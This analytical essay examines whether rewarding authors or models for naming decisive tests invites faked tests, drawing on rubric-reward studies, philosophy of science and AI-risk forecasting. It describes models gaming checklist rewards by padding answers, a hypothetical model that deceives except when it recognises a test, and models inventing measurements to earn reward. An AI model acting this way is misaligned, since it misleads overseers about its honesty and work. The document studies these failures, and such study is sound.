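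| Treating something unstated as if the answer had stated it | 34.6% | The vague test gives no rates, but the checker assumes 4% and 20%. The infeasible test doesn't say where the purged text would come from, but the checker assumes that someone has it. |
| Accepting a related idea, or the right general topic, as the specific thing required | 29.4% | Asking the model about its views on deception is on the right topic, so the checker accepts it as a test of A against B. |

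The strong checker made about a seventh as many of these errors, with nearly the same mix of error types. A better rater would therefore probably let through fewer faked tests, but the ones it missed would be of much the same kinds.

Even a perfect checker would pass a test that nobody intends to run if the rubric didn't cover intentions. Mahmoud and colleagues found a comparable problem in medicine. Judges given the rubric preferred the answers of the model trained under the strong checker for 85.8% of questions, but without the rubric the same judges preferred the untrained model's answers for 78.4%. The trained model's answers were more complete, but less accurate and much longer.

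The content of the rubrics is a plausible explanation. They gave 90.2% of their total weight to the presence of something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and only 8.6% to correctness or the absence of a fault. During training, the share of presence criteria that the model met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while it met slightly fewer of the others. "Proposes an experiment" is a presence criterion, and the faults that make an experiment useless are harder to list in advance. The researchers note that they have shown only a correlation and did not retrain the model on a more balanced rubric to see whether the problem went away.

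### How much an empty mention earns

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) examines the usual way of turning a checklist into a reward, which is to add up the points. Each criterion is worth a fixed number of points, however hard it is to satisfy. In medicine, a correct decision about whether a patient needs emergency care may earn no more than a reminder to drink water, so a model that misses the decision can make up the lost points by adding reminders.

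After such training, a small model's coverage of the checklist rose from 26.6 to 32.1 out of 100. Its score on physicians' separate criteria for whether the answer was right for the patient fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Told only that a baby had a fever, the trained model wrote almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case.

In the experiment most relevant to named tests, the researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 medical questions and recorded how the reward changed. Mentioning a specific checklist item without analysing it added 7.3 points, 32% of the 22.7 points added by real substance that nobody had asked for, and took far less work. Mentioning only the general topic added nothing. If research rubrics worked the same way, "further work on evaluation awareness is needed" would add nothing, but naming a specific experiment with no thought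 behind it would add a fair amount. Recommending an unnecessary medical test did not lower the score, because no criterion penalised it. An irrelevant experiment could escape penalty for the same reason.

In everyday dialogue, an empty mention raised the reward 13% as much as added substance did. In science it produced no detectable increase, and 195 of the 300 edits left the reward unchanged. The science criteria required work, such as deriving a threshold energy from an invariant quantity in relativity, which a model can't do by just mentioning a derivation.

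### Whether loose wording is to blame

The science result gives defenders of named tests good grounds to reply that these experiments may reveal a weakness in loosely written criteria rather than in the practice of naming tests. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, likewise trace high scores for poor answers to missing or underspecified criteria. When they had one model search for such gaps and another repair them, the repaired rubrics picked the better of two answers 77.1% of the time on average, compared with 70.1% for rubrics that a model wrote in one go.

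A developer could therefore replace the criterion "proposes an experiment" with "derives a different predicted rate from each reading". The explicit conclusion would pass if its author added a sentence on how each reading leads to its rate. The vague test fails because it contains no rates. The question about whether deception is acceptable also fails, because an honest derivation from B gives the same answer as A, "no".

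But *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* also contains evidence that limits the reply. After training, the science model's answers still lost 11.2 points on a separate measure of whether they were focused and suited to the person asking. Padding them with correct, relevant material that no criterion required still raised the reward. Under a strict criterion, a model might offer six sound tests where one would do, making the one that matters hard to find. In medicine, loose wording was not the whole problem. When the researchers left the criteria unchanged but gave credit only when a whole group of them was met, the model's loss on the physicians' criteria shrank by about a third.

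Strict criteria also need a checker that can apply them. In the science runs by Mahmoud and colleagues, the panel rejected up to 75% of the weak checker's new credits, a higher share than in medicine. Science tasks are therefore not safe in general, but this does not show that demands for derivations fail under a weak checker, because the two studies used different science rubrics.

A well-written criterion would probably remove most vague and irrelevant tests, because a competent rater can find their faults from the text alone. It would be less effective against infeasible tests, whose predictions can still follow correctly from the readings, and it would do nothing about tests that nobody intends to run. A model that reliably satisfied this strict criterion would have learned to find experiments for which the readings predict different outcomes, which is a large part of what honest authors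 do. But it could still mislead readers about whether anyone can or will run those experiments.

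## The case that honest writers sometimes have no test to offer

Any reward for naming a separating test, however strict, depends on there being a test to name. When nobody knows of a workable one, a candid author gets no credit, and an author who wants the credit makes up a test. Some candid authors will also make one up under pressure from an editor or a rubric.

A missing test counts against an author only where a candid author could have found one. Suppose, as before, that half of all authors are candid and that 20% of the others name a test, good or bad. If no workable test exists and the candid authors know it, none of them names one. Of every 100 authors, 50 candid ones and 40 others then name no test, so a missing test raises the chance that an author is candid from 50% to about 56%. The ten who name a test all come from the other group.

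Pierre Duhem, W. V. Quine and Imre Lakatos each gave reasons to think that decisive tests are scarcer than Popper and Platt supposed.

### Duhem's bundle of assumptions

The French physicist Pierre Duhem argued in *Physical Theory and Experiment* that an experiment never tests one hypothesis alone. Franz Neumann had assumed that the vibrations in polarised light run parallel to the plane of polarisation. Otto Wiener worked out that, if so, a certain arrangement of beams should produce bands of light and dark. The bands did not appear, and Wiener concluded that Neumann was wrong. But the prediction also relied on other assumptions, including that the average kinetic energy of the vibration determines how bright the light is. Henri Poincaré showed that physicists could keep Neumann's assumption if they measured brightness by potential energy instead. The experiment therefore proved that at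 least one of the assumptions was false, but not which one.

Duhem concluded that physics has no crucial experiments, meaning experiments that refute one theory and thereby establish its rival. The usual example was Léon Foucault's finding that light travels more slowly in water than in air, which the wave theory predicted and Newton's particle theory ruled out. Duhem objected that the result counted against Newton's whole system of optics, and that physicists could probably have built another particle theory to fit it. He also argued that even a complete refutation of particles would not have proved that light was a wave in a mechanical medium, because there might be a third possibility. James Clerk Maxwell later supplied one by describing light as an electrical disturbance.

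Duhem thought physiologists had an easier time, since they could cut a nerve and see whether the limb still moved. Most later philosophers have applied his argument to every science. It applies to the deception result, where the test with rewritten questions needs at least five auxiliary assumptions.

| Assumption | What could happen if it is false | Reading that would wrongly gain |
|---|---|---|
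| The model takes the rewritten questions for ordinary use | It recognises them as tests and deceives on only 4%, although B is right | A |
| The rewritten questions are as tempting as the originals | The rate is low whatever the training did | A |
| The scorer catches deception equally well in both sets | The scorer overlooks deception in chattier answers, so the rate looks low | A |
| If training worked, it worked for new wording too | The model is honest only on questions phrased like the originals, so the rate returns to 20% | B |
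| The model runs with the same instructions and settings | A changed instruction raises or lowers the rate by itself | Either |

Running the earlier model on the rewritten questions would help with two of these. A deception rate near 20% before safety training would suggest that the questions are tempting enough and that the scorer can catch deception.

The assumption about new wording is more awkward because it hides a third reading, C. Training might have taught the model to answer honestly when a question is phrased in a familiar way, without removing the general tendency or teaching the model to recognise tests. C predicts about 20% on the rewritten questions, as B does, so that result would not support B over C. An author who noticed this could propose another test, with questions that are worded in an unfamiliar way and openly labelled as a test. B predicts a low rate on those questions,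 and C predicts about 20%.

Duhem's argument does not excuse an author from naming a test, since a result can still change how likely each reading is if the test's assumptions probably hold. An author has a much better excuse for not naming one after finding that an assumption fails, for example because the trained model identifies nearly all the rewritten questions as tests.

### Quine's web and Lakatos's hindsight

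W. V. Quine, an American philosopher, extended Duhem's point in 1951 to everything a person believes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Quine's picture of beliefs as a web that touches experience only at its edges. Someone who believes there are brick houses on Elm Street but sees none can drop the belief, or decide that they are on a different street, are wrong about what brick looks like, or are hallucinating. Quine held that a person can keep any belief "come what may" by changing enough of the others, although people normally prefer the smallest change.

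Larry Laudan objected in 1990 that this describes what people can do, not what they can reasonably do. A member of camp B could explain away every low deception rate by supposing that the model had recognised the test, but that would become unreasonable if good measurements kept showing that it hadn't. The encyclopedia answers on Quine's behalf that standards of reasonableness are also part of the web, so people can revise them too. This matters mainly when camps disagree about what counts as evidence.

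The philosopher Imre Lakatos, in *Criticism and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*, used an invented example to show how scientists protect a theory in practice. A planet strays slightly from the path that Newton's theory predicts, and the Newtonians suggest that a small unseen planet is pulling on it. When telescopes find nothing, they suggest that a dust cloud hides the small planet, and when a satellite finds no cloud, they blame the satellite's instruments. Lakatos did not regard this as cheating, provided that each step added a checkable claim and some of those claims turned out to be true.

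Nineteenth-century astronomers twice proposed an unseen planet to explain an odd orbit. The first proposal, for Uranus, led to the discovery of Neptune in 1846. The second was for Mercury, but the proposed planet, Vulcan, did not exist, and Einstein's general relativity later explained the orbit. An astronomer with both puzzles and no later knowledge would have had good reason to propose a planet each time.

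Lakatos inferred that scientists recognise an experiment as crucial only in hindsight, after one side has repeatedly failed to respond with anything new. Thomas Young claimed in 1802 that sending light through two slits had settled whether light was made of waves or particles. Other physicists agreed only much later, after Augustin-Jean Fresnel had developed the wave theory further and the Newtonians had failed to match its progress.

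Young did name the right experiment, so his example shows that acceptance can be slow, and it helps authors without a test less than it seems to. The history of atomic weights, which Lakatos also tells, gives them a stronger defence. In 1815, William Prout proposed that the atomic weights of all pure elements are whole numbers. Some measured weights were not, and Prout's followers blamed impure samples. The obvious test was to purify the samples further and weigh them again. Chemists did this for decades, and in 1860 Jean Stas concluded that Prout's idea had no foundation.

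Both camps had assumed that chemical methods can separate any two pure elements. After 1910, Ernest Rutherford's school worked out that atoms can differ in weight and still behave identically in every chemical reaction. Chlorine's weight of about 35.5, for instance, is an average over two kinds of atom, which chemical purification could not have revealed. An honest chemist who named a test in 1860 would have named the wrong one, because the right one required an idea that nobody had yet.

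### What new instruments and theories can change

In 1991, Laudan and Jarrett Leplin argued against the claim that every theory has a rival that no possible evidence could separate from it. Singh (2022) sets out their three premises. What people can observe depends on the knowledge and technology of the time. Theories usually need auxiliary information before they predict anything observable. That information is unstable, because researchers can find errors in it and add to it. Two theories with identical predictions today may therefore make different ones in ten years. For example, readings A and B would be easier to tell apart if researchers could reliably detect from a model's internal states that it had recognised a test.

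Laudan and Leplin also argued that two theories can make the same predictions and still have different amounts of support. The seminar slides *Larry Laudan and Jarrett Leplin* (2020) outline two of their examples. In the first, magnetism preserved in rocks supports the theory of continental drift. That theory also implies that regions have changed climate, so the magnetism indirectly supports the climate claim, even though the climate claim doesn't predict the magnetism. In the second, boys in a study read scripture for years and reached puberty. The hypothesis that reading scripture brings on puberty predicts this result, but so does every other hypothesis, and the study supports none of them.

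As in the magnetism example, an author who has no direct test may still have indirect evidence. If a well-supported general account of how safety training works implied reading B, evidence for that account from other models would support B here. The author could say so instead of inventing an experiment.

Acuña and Dieks (2013), in *Another Look at Empirical Equivalence and Underdetermination of Theory Choice*, accept most of this reply's reasoning but deny that it refutes the problem. In their view, it shows that science has tools that may eventually lead out of an impasse. They apply it to Hendrik Lorentz's theory of the ether and Einstein's special relativity, which make the same predictions. Tools that may work eventually are little help to an author who has to finish a paper now. The reply is a strong objection to the claim that no test is possible, but it hardly weakens the claim that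 no test is known.

André Kukla pointed out that for any theory, a philosopher can construct a rival on which the world obeys the theory whenever somebody observes it and behaves differently the rest of the time. No new instrument might seem able to rule out such a rival. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Kyle Stanford dismisses these inventions as ordinary scepticism, no more troubling for science than for any other kind of knowledge. Reading B has almost the same form, since it holds that the model behaves well only under test. But B is a serious hypothesis, because language models often detect tests, whereas planets cannot detect that they are being observed. Researchers can test B as long as the model sometimes mistakes a test for ordinary use. If it never did, no staged test would work, and they would have to rely on records of real use or on the model's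 internals.

### A dispute that waited 29 years for a test

The best-known example of a test that came late is from physics. Quantum mechanics allows two particles to be linked so that measuring one lets a physicist predict with certainty the result of the same measurement on the other, however far apart they are. In 1935, Albert Einstein, Boris Podolsky and Nathan Rosen argued that the second particle must have had the measured property all along. Quantum mechanics does not describe that property, so they concluded that the theory is incomplete. Niels Bohr disagreed, but neither side had an experiment for which the two views predicted different results, and many physicists came to treat the matter as philosophy.

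John Bell found a difference in 1964. In a simpler version that other physicists published five years later, two distant experimenters each choose between two measurements, and every result is either +1 or −1. Suppose that each pair of particles carries instructions that fix all the results in advance, whatever the experimenter at the other end chooses to measure. Call the fixed results *A* and *A′* on one side, and *B* and *B′* on the other, and consider this quantity:

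*A*(*B* + *B′*) + *A′*(*B* − *B′*)

The second bracket is zero if *B* and *B′* are equal, and the first is zero if they are opposite. Either way, the total is +2 or −2, so its average over many pairs must lie between −2 and 2. Quantum mechanics predicts averages of up to 2√2, or about 2.83.

Stuart Freedman and John Clauser ran the first test of this kind in 1972, and the result favoured quantum mechanics. As Duhem would have expected, defenders of fixed instructions could still blame auxiliary assumptions. The detectors missed most of the particles, so the recorded ones might have been unrepresentative, and some signal might have passed between the two sides. In 2015, a team in Delft became the first to rule out both possibilities in a single experiment. The team placed its detectors 1.3 kilometres apart and measured an average of 2.42, with an uncertainty of 0.20. Defenders can still suppose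 that the particles' instructions and the experimenters' choices were somehow coordinated from the start, though few physicists take this seriously.

Bell's result shows that a dispute can look untestable merely because nobody has thought of the test. It does not show that every dispute has a test, and it settled only part of what Einstein and Bohr had argued about. The experiments ruled out fixed instructions of the local kind, but several interpretations of quantum mechanics survive because they all predict the same results. If a journal had insisted on a test in 1950, a physicist would have had to make one up. The physicist would have been right to write that no test was known, but wrong to write that none was possible.

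### Camps that disagree about which tests count

Some camps in alignment research do not agree on what is worth measuring, whereas physicists who disagreed about quantum mechanics could at least agree on measuring Bell's quantity. One camp holds that researchers can learn a good deal about future models from experiments on present ones. Another holds that such experiments reveal little about systems much more capable than people, which is where it expects the real danger.

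In an older forum exchange, a researcher who favoured experiments predicted that a typical member of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group known for its pessimism about alignment, would find almost any experimental result less informative than the researcher did, and would think most experiments not worth running. The researcher offered to bet on this or to pick candidate experiments. A participant who spoke for MIRI's outlook made the same prediction but was less sure of the cause. MIRI might be pessimistic about experiments in particular, or about all alignment work. To tell which, the participant suggested also comparing the two sides' opinions of conceptual work. The participants disagreed about the value of experiments on AI, but they could still name a test that would help explain why they disagreed.

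The researcher then gave the example of testing whether larger models cope better or worse with data unlike their training data. Experts had disagreed beforehand, and the researcher had guessed wrong, so the answer seemed informative. Another participant replied that neither answer had any clear bearing on alignment. Highly capable AI would have to cope well with unfamiliar situations almost by definition, and the participant's worry was that its good behaviour would carry over less well than its abilities. The experiment separated two views about models, but it was not a crux for this participant. The same person was interested in a project that trained a model to avoid describing violence, because it might reveal what the model had learned in place of the intended idea. Even the sceptical camp accepted some experiments, though far fewer.

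Carlsmith answers several arguments for this scepticism. One is that nobody can safely run the most important test, which would mean giving a superintelligent system a real opportunity to take over and seeing whether it declined. Carlsmith agrees, but replies that people make sound predictions about situations they have not observed. Someone who knows Bob well can be confident, before handing him a knife, that he won't stab them. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because people have long experience of other people with knives and none of superintelligent systems with power.

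Another argument is that new abilities bring new problems. Carlsmith answers that researchers could experiment on the more capable systems, as long as those systems had no immediate opportunity to take over. The sceptics doubt that this condition would hold. An author who wanted a test both camps would accept would first have to settle that disagreement, and experiments on today's models cannot settle it directly.

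This suggests dividing the conclusion about the deception result into two parts. The first is whether training removed the tendency from this model, which rewritten questions might help to answer. The second is whether similar training would work on a far more capable model. On that part, a rate of 5% on the rewritten questions would encourage one camp but not change the other's view. A candid author could name a test for the first part and admit to having none for the second that both camps would accept.

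### Research that nobody can check yet

Carlsmith uses "conceptual research" to mean work that people can judge only by thinking about it, without much help from experiments or mathematics. In normal science, people have that help, and "number-go-up" work is easier still to judge because they need only check whether a measured score improved. The classification doesn't depend on how hard the thinking is. Carlsmith counts Einstein's relativity as normal science because it made predictions, even though it was a great conceptual advance. Work can also move between the groups. As AI models improved, researchers became able to test once purely theoretical ideas about deceptive models.

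A commenter on Carlsmith's essay objected that normal science depends on conceptual thinking too, and invented a character called Emma to show it. Emma accepts only testable questions. She reads in one place that nerve cells take about 1 millisecond to reabsorb certain chemical signals, and in another that they take about 10. She repeats both experiments, gets the same two numbers, and concludes that biology is messy and that measurements depend on the method. The commenter's explanation was that the first experiment had measured how quickly the signals left the gap between cells, and that the experimenters had wrongly assumed they left mainly by reabsorption. Emma never considers this because it starts from a doubt about what the experiment measures, not from a result.

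Carlsmith replied that once somebody has suggested the explanation, an experiment can probably check it. Both points seem right, and together they describe many honest authors' position. An author may suspect that the deception test set does not measure what it appears to measure, but be unable to say what is wrong with it. A rule against mentioning doubts without proposing a test would suppress the kind of thought that leads to tests.

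The commenter also pointed out that a reader can usually check an AI model's claim that a paper lacks a specific important idea, but can't check its claim that nothing is missing. A statement that no test is known has the same weakness.

### Saying that no test is known

Authors in this position could state the readings, say that they know of no test, explain why, and describe what would have to change. If the company had tried the rewritten questions and found that the model saw through them, its conclusion might run:

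> The deception rate fell from 20% to 4%. Either training removed the tendency to deceive, or the model learned to recognise test questions. No known test would separate these two readings. The model identified 94 of 100 rewritten questions as tests, so both readings predict a low deception rate on them. A test would become possible if someone could write questions that the model cannot tell from ordinary use, or could stop it from recognising tests without otherwise changing its behaviour.

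This is much better than the vague conclusion. Readers can check the figure of 94 and will know when the situation has changed. The author also takes a risk, because one reader with a workable test can show that the search was careless. Here, a reader might suggest examining records of ordinary use, and the author would need a reason for not doing so, such as lack of access.

But the form is cheap to imitate. An author who had never tried to rewrite the questions could produce this:

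> No known test would decide between A and B, because deception depends on a model's inner dispositions, and behaviour is only indirect evidence of them. Progress will require a more mature science of machine intentions.

It sounds thoughtful and offends neither camp, but it hides the fact that a few days' work might have helped to settle the matter. The reason it gives would apply equally to any result about deception, whereas the first author's reason is specific to these questions and this model. A rater could learn to look for that difference. A model could then learn to supply specific reasons, including invented measurements, and a rater who could not see the underlying data would have trouble spotting the invented ones.

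This form is even easier to fake than a test, since the author doesn't have to invent an experiment or derive predictions. To expose it, a rater has to think of a test the author left out, which is harder than finding fault with one the author proposed.

A developer would also struggle to decide how many points "no test is known" should earn. In the earlier example, naming a test earned 3 points, the easiest sentence that looked like a test averaged 2.7, and an attempt at a good test averaged 2.65 after objections. Suppose that "no test is known" also earns 3 points, and that when it is false, raters think of an available test and withhold the points one time in twenty. A false statement then averages 3 × 0.95 = 2.85, more than either alternative, so the model would learn to stop proposing tests. If the developer cuts the award to 2 points, a true statement earns less than a faked test, and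 the model would learn to invent tests for disputes that have none. To reward honesty in both kinds of dispute, raters would need to know whether a test was available.

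## Measuring how well a named test would separate the readings

Raters would also need to judge how good a test is before anyone has run it, and people disagree about whether this can be done. Platt's routine depends on researchers being able to do it, while Lakatos thought that only hindsight shows which experiments were crucial. People who worry about faked tests can agree with Platt about careful experts and still doubt that a hurried rater could judge a test in advance.

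Before running a test, anyone who can say how likely each outcome is under each reading can use statistics to calculate how much they should learn from the test on average.

### Likelihood ratios and information gain

In the deception example, a rate above 12% on the rewritten questions counts as high, since 12% is midway between the predictions of readings A and B. If all the auxiliary assumptions held, a high rate would be nearly certain under B and nearly impossible under A. An author who is less sure of the assumptions might put the chance of a high rate at 0.8 under B, because the model could recognise the rewritten questions as tests, and at 0.3 under A, because a change in the instructions could push the rate up by itself.

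The likelihood ratio is the probability of an outcome under one reading divided by its probability under the other. For a high rate it is 0.8 / 0.3, or about 2.7, in favour of B. For a low rate it is 0.7 / 0.2, or 3.5, in favour of A. A reader updates by multiplying their prior odds by this ratio. Someone who starts with even odds would think B 73% likely after a high rate and 22% likely after a low one.

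The expected information gain of a test is the average amount by which it reduces a person's uncertainty. If the person gives B a probability of *p*, that uncertainty, measured in bits, is:

*H*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*)

Even odds mean 1 bit of uncertainty. The uncertainty falls to 0.845 bits after a high rate, which has an overall probability of 0.55, and to 0.764 bits after a low one. The average is 0.55 × 0.845 + 0.45 × 0.764 = 0.81, so the test is worth about 0.19 bits. A test that always gave the right answer would be worth 1 bit. If the author trusted the assumptions enough to write 0.95 and 0.05 instead of 0.8 and 0.3, the test would be worth 0.71 bits, so doubts about the assumptions reduce its value by about half a bit.

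The same calculation lets us compare the various kinds of faked test on one scale. The probabilities below are invented, and "the outcome" means whichever result supposedly favours B.

| Test | Chance of the outcome if A is right | Chance if B is right | Bits if someone runs it | Chance that someone runs it | Expected bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewritten questions | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.19 | 100% | 0.19 |
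| Rewritten questions that nobody plans to use | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.19 | 2% | 0.004 |
| Watching the model for longer | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.002 | 100% | 0.002 |
| Retraining without any text about AI evaluations | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.71 | 0.1% | 0.0007 |
| Asking the model whether deception is acceptable | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 | 100% | 0 |

The retraining test would rank first on logic alone, but almost last once its cost is counted. Multiplying a test's score by the chance that someone runs it is fair only if that chance doesn't depend on which reading is right. If the company would avoid a test because it expected an embarrassing result, the lack of a result would also be evidence.

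In the last column, a good test that nobody plans to run and a vague test that somebody will run get similar scores, so it is better for a rater to record the test's quality and its likelihood of being run separately.

### Whose probabilities to use

The score depends heavily on figures that are hard to check. Suppose the model is more likely to see through the rewritten questions than the author thought, so that the chance of a high rate under B is 0.4 rather than 0.8. The test then scores only 0.008 bits, less than a twentieth as much. A rater can't tell from the paragraph which figure is right. A developer can't safely use the author's figures either, because a model whose reward depended on them would soon learn to write 0.99 and 0.01.

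In some sciences, the probabilities come from equations. *Bayesian Model Discovery with Language Models* (Yuh, Park and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a drug that slows an enzyme. The drug might compete with the molecule the enzyme acts on, or attach to another part of the enzyme. Both explanations may fit the first measurements, but they predict different reaction rates once a scientist adds a large amount of that molecule. In the paper's system, a language model proposes equations, and a separate program fits them to the data and picks the experiment with the highest expected information gain. On four sets of simulated problems, the system ended with smaller prediction errors than the rival methods. So scoring experiments in advance can work, at least where every hypothesis is an equation.

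Yuh and colleagues divide the gain into information about which equation is right and information about the numbers in it. Both camps expect the 500 extra questions in the old style to give a rate near 4%, so those questions would provide almost only information about the numbers.

The score covers only the explanations already on the list. Yuh and colleagues acknowledge that if the right one is missing, more data will not supply it. The calculation for the deception test left out reading C, honesty only on familiar wording. A high rate is about as likely under C as under B. If the three readings start out equally likely, a high rate raises the probability of B from 33% to 42%, much less than the rise from 50% to 73% when C was left out.

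Some critics object to using single probabilities at all. CSET's *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from a policy research centre at Georgetown University, argues that uncertainty about AI risk comes mostly from ignorance rather than chance. If a die has a star on one face, two blank faces and three faces that nobody has seen, the chance of rolling a star is between 1/6 and 4/6, and a single figure would hide how little anyone knows. For the deception test, this would mean reporting a range. If the chance of a high rate under B is between 0.4 and 0.8, the test is worth between 0.008 and 0.19 bits. Where the value falls in that range depends on how often the model recognises the rewritten questions, so that is the first thing to find out.

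### Two measures for people who disagree

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people predict events, has applied the same mathematics to disputes about AI risk. Its measures concern a main question, such as whether AI will cause a catastrophe by 2100, and a possible crux that will be answered sooner.

The value of information is how much a person expects the answer to the crux to improve their forecast on the main question. It uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability is from another. For a forecast that moves from *p* to *q*, the divergence is:

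*D*(*q*, *p*) = *q* log (*q* / *p*) + (1 − *q*) log ((1 − *q*) / (1 − *p*))

The value of information, also called expected information gain, is the average of this divergence over the possible answers, weighted by how likely the person thinks each one is.

Suppose someone puts the chance of catastrophe at 20% and sees a 10% chance of an event that would raise the forecast to 50%. To be consistent, they must lower the forecast to 16.7% if the event doesn't happen, since 0.1 × 50 + 0.9 × 16.7 = 20. The divergence from the original forecast is 0.322 bits for the rise and 0.005 bits for the fall, so the expected value of learning whether the event happens is 0.1 × 0.322 + 0.9 × 0.005 = 0.037 bits. This is about 5% of the maximum, the 0.722 bits from learning whether the catastrophe will happen.

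Reporting a crux's value as a share of the maximum makes it possible to compare people who start with different estimates of the risk. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% has little uncertainty left to remove, so the value of every crux, measured in bits, is close to zero for them.

The value of discrimination is two people's current disagreement minus their expected disagreement after they learn the answer to a question. Disagreement is the sum of the divergences in both directions, and the expectation uses a probability for each answer that lies between the two people's estimates. A negative value means that learning the answer would probably increase their disagreement.

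In the deception example, suppose a member of camp A gives reading B a 10% chance, a member of camp B gives it 90%, and both accept the figures of 0.8 and 0.3. A high rate would move them to 23% and 96%, and a low rate would move them to 3% and 72%. On average, the gap between them would shrink from 80 percentage points to about 71, or by 11%. So a fairly good test would leave most of a dispute between convinced opponents unresolved.

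The measure is highest when two people agree about what each answer would mean but disagree about how likely each answer is. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues imagine Alice, who puts the risk of extinction at 1%, and Bob, who puts it at 40%. Both think extinction is very likely if AI causes an economic explosion by 2030 and very unlikely otherwise. Alice gives the explosion a 1% chance, while Bob gives it 44%. Learning whether it happened would remove nearly all their disagreement.

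### A two-month search for cruxes

Real opponents differed greatly from Alice and Bob. Rosenberg and colleagues ran an adversarial collaboration, a project that opponents carry out jointly, and a version of their study appeared in the journal *Risk Analysis* in 2025. In April and May 2023, the project brought together 11 people who were sceptical that AI would cause an existential catastrophe (human extinction or a permanent collapse of civilisation) by 2100 and 11 who were concerned about it. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with outstanding records in predicting events. Most of the concerned participants were AI safety specialists or researchers who knew the field well.

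The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Participants argued on a forum and in video calls, where each person had to summarise the other's view before the pair looked for cruxes. Participants and organisers came up with about 250 ideas. The organisers turned the most promising into 33 questions and asked for a ten-minute forecast on each. They also asked for forecasts of about an hour each on four questions.

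The participants converged very little. The sceptics' median forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them, but three of the six attributed the change to growing attention to AI risk among politicians and the public, not to anything they had heard in the project. Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the remaining gap, since each side could summarise the other's best arguments well. Limited movement is common in such projects. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed researchers who had taken part in them. About 34% reported that beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no shift and 41% said it was complicated.

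The crux that most narrowed the disagreement between opponents was whether METR or a similar evaluator would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues worked through the figures for a typical pair of opponents, whom they named Blake and Yael.

| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap in percentage points |
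|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| If evaluators find these abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| If they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |
| Chance that they find them | 15% | 31.5% | |

Finding the abilities would widen the gap. The crux counts as bringing the pair together only because not finding them is more likely and would make Yael less worried. With a combined probability of 22% for the finding, the expected reduction on this measure is 5.35% of their disagreement. Rosenberg and colleagues translate this into an expected gap of 21.48 points. A plain average of the two gaps gives about 21.7, so by either method the best crux is expected to close roughly one point out of 23.

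Even that point depends on whose odds the calculation uses. If the finding has the 31.5% chance Yael gives it, Yael's two possible forecasts average back to 22.9%, because a consistent forecaster cannot expect their forecast to rise or fall on average. The gap shrinks on average only because the calculation mixes in Blake's lower figure. By Yael's odds alone, we would not expect the crux to narrow the gap at all.

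### Different tests for different camps

The groups found different questions informative. Among the questions that would resolve by 2030, the most valuable to the concerned group was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would halve their estimates of the risk. It gave the median member 2.43% of the maximum value of information and the median sceptic nothing. The sceptics' most valuable question, at 1.15%, was whether the typical superforecaster would come to put the risk of extinction at 5% or more. Each group would therefore learn most from whether people who reason as it does changed their minds. Such people would presumably have seen new evidence, so this probably isn't mere deference.

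A theoretical solution to the alignment problem shows the difference most clearly. Both groups gave it a 5% chance by 2030. If it happened, the median concerned participant would lower their forecast from 25% to 2%, while the median sceptic's forecast would not change. The sceptics distrusted long theoretical arguments and wanted to see dangerous behaviour in real systems. An author who named such a solution as the test between the two groups would therefore misdescribe one side, since the result could nearly settle the question for one group without mattering to the other.

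Part of the dispute was also about timing, which a test due by 2030 can do little to resolve. Both groups expected AI to outperform people at nearly all economically important mental work by 2100. But the concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. The groups' median chances of a very bad outcome from AI within the next thousand years were 40% and 30%, much closer than their forecasts for 2100.

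The Forecasting Research Institute gives a more general reason to expect low scores. People who disagree greatly are unlikely to share one decisive question, because if they did, they would probably already disagree less. Alice and Bob can continue to disagree so much only because they expect very different economic growth, and evidence about growth arrives every year. The argument is weaker for a new result such as the fall from 20% to 4%, because the camps may not yet have had time to look for a decisive test, or the money to run it.

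### Whether effort produces better questions

A second study from the same institute suggests that people can find more informative questions by searching for them deliberately. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters. They asked each person which events would greatly change their estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and which further events would matter after those. They used the responses to write 75 questions, and eight forecasters, most of them officially recognised superforecasters, estimated how the answer to each question would affect their views.

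The researchers then compared 13 of the 75 questions from the interviews with the ten AI questions that had attracted the most forecasters on two popular websites. Nine of the 13 scored higher than all ten popular questions. Among questions with answers due by 2030, those from the interviews were nine times as informative on average (*p* = 0.025). Among questions with later dates, they were 11 times as informative, but the difference was not statistically significant.

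The best interview question, about AI causing deaths on a large scale and drawing an ineffective response, scored 6.34% of the maximum, while the best popular question scored 0.28%. Such scoring requires precise questions. The second-best interview question, for example, asks whether AI systems will take away people's rights or freedoms on a large scale by 2030, and lists conditions that would count, such as an asset freeze affecting at least 1% of a country's population for over a year.

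The comparison favors the interviews more than it may appear to. Forecasting websites aren't designed to find questions that bear on extinction, and their users often pick questions that matter for other reasons. The 13 questions had also been filtered. Although the interview questions were "nine times as informative", most still scored a few per cent of the maximum or less. McCaslin and colleagues warn that the method takes a great deal of work, so a developer would have to automate much of it to apply it to thousands of training examples.

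### How far to trust the scores

Both studies rely on people's predictions about how they would change their minds, and those predictions can be unstable. Rosenberg and colleagues asked twice about a pair of AI-caused disasters, the second much worse than the first. In ten-minute forecasts, the median concerned participant predicted they would put the risk of existential catastrophe at 37% after such events. When participants spent about an hour on the question, the median was 17%, lower than most of their starting estimates. Individual answers ranged from 6% to 90%. A rater who scored a test in ten minutes might therefore get even the direction of an update wrong.

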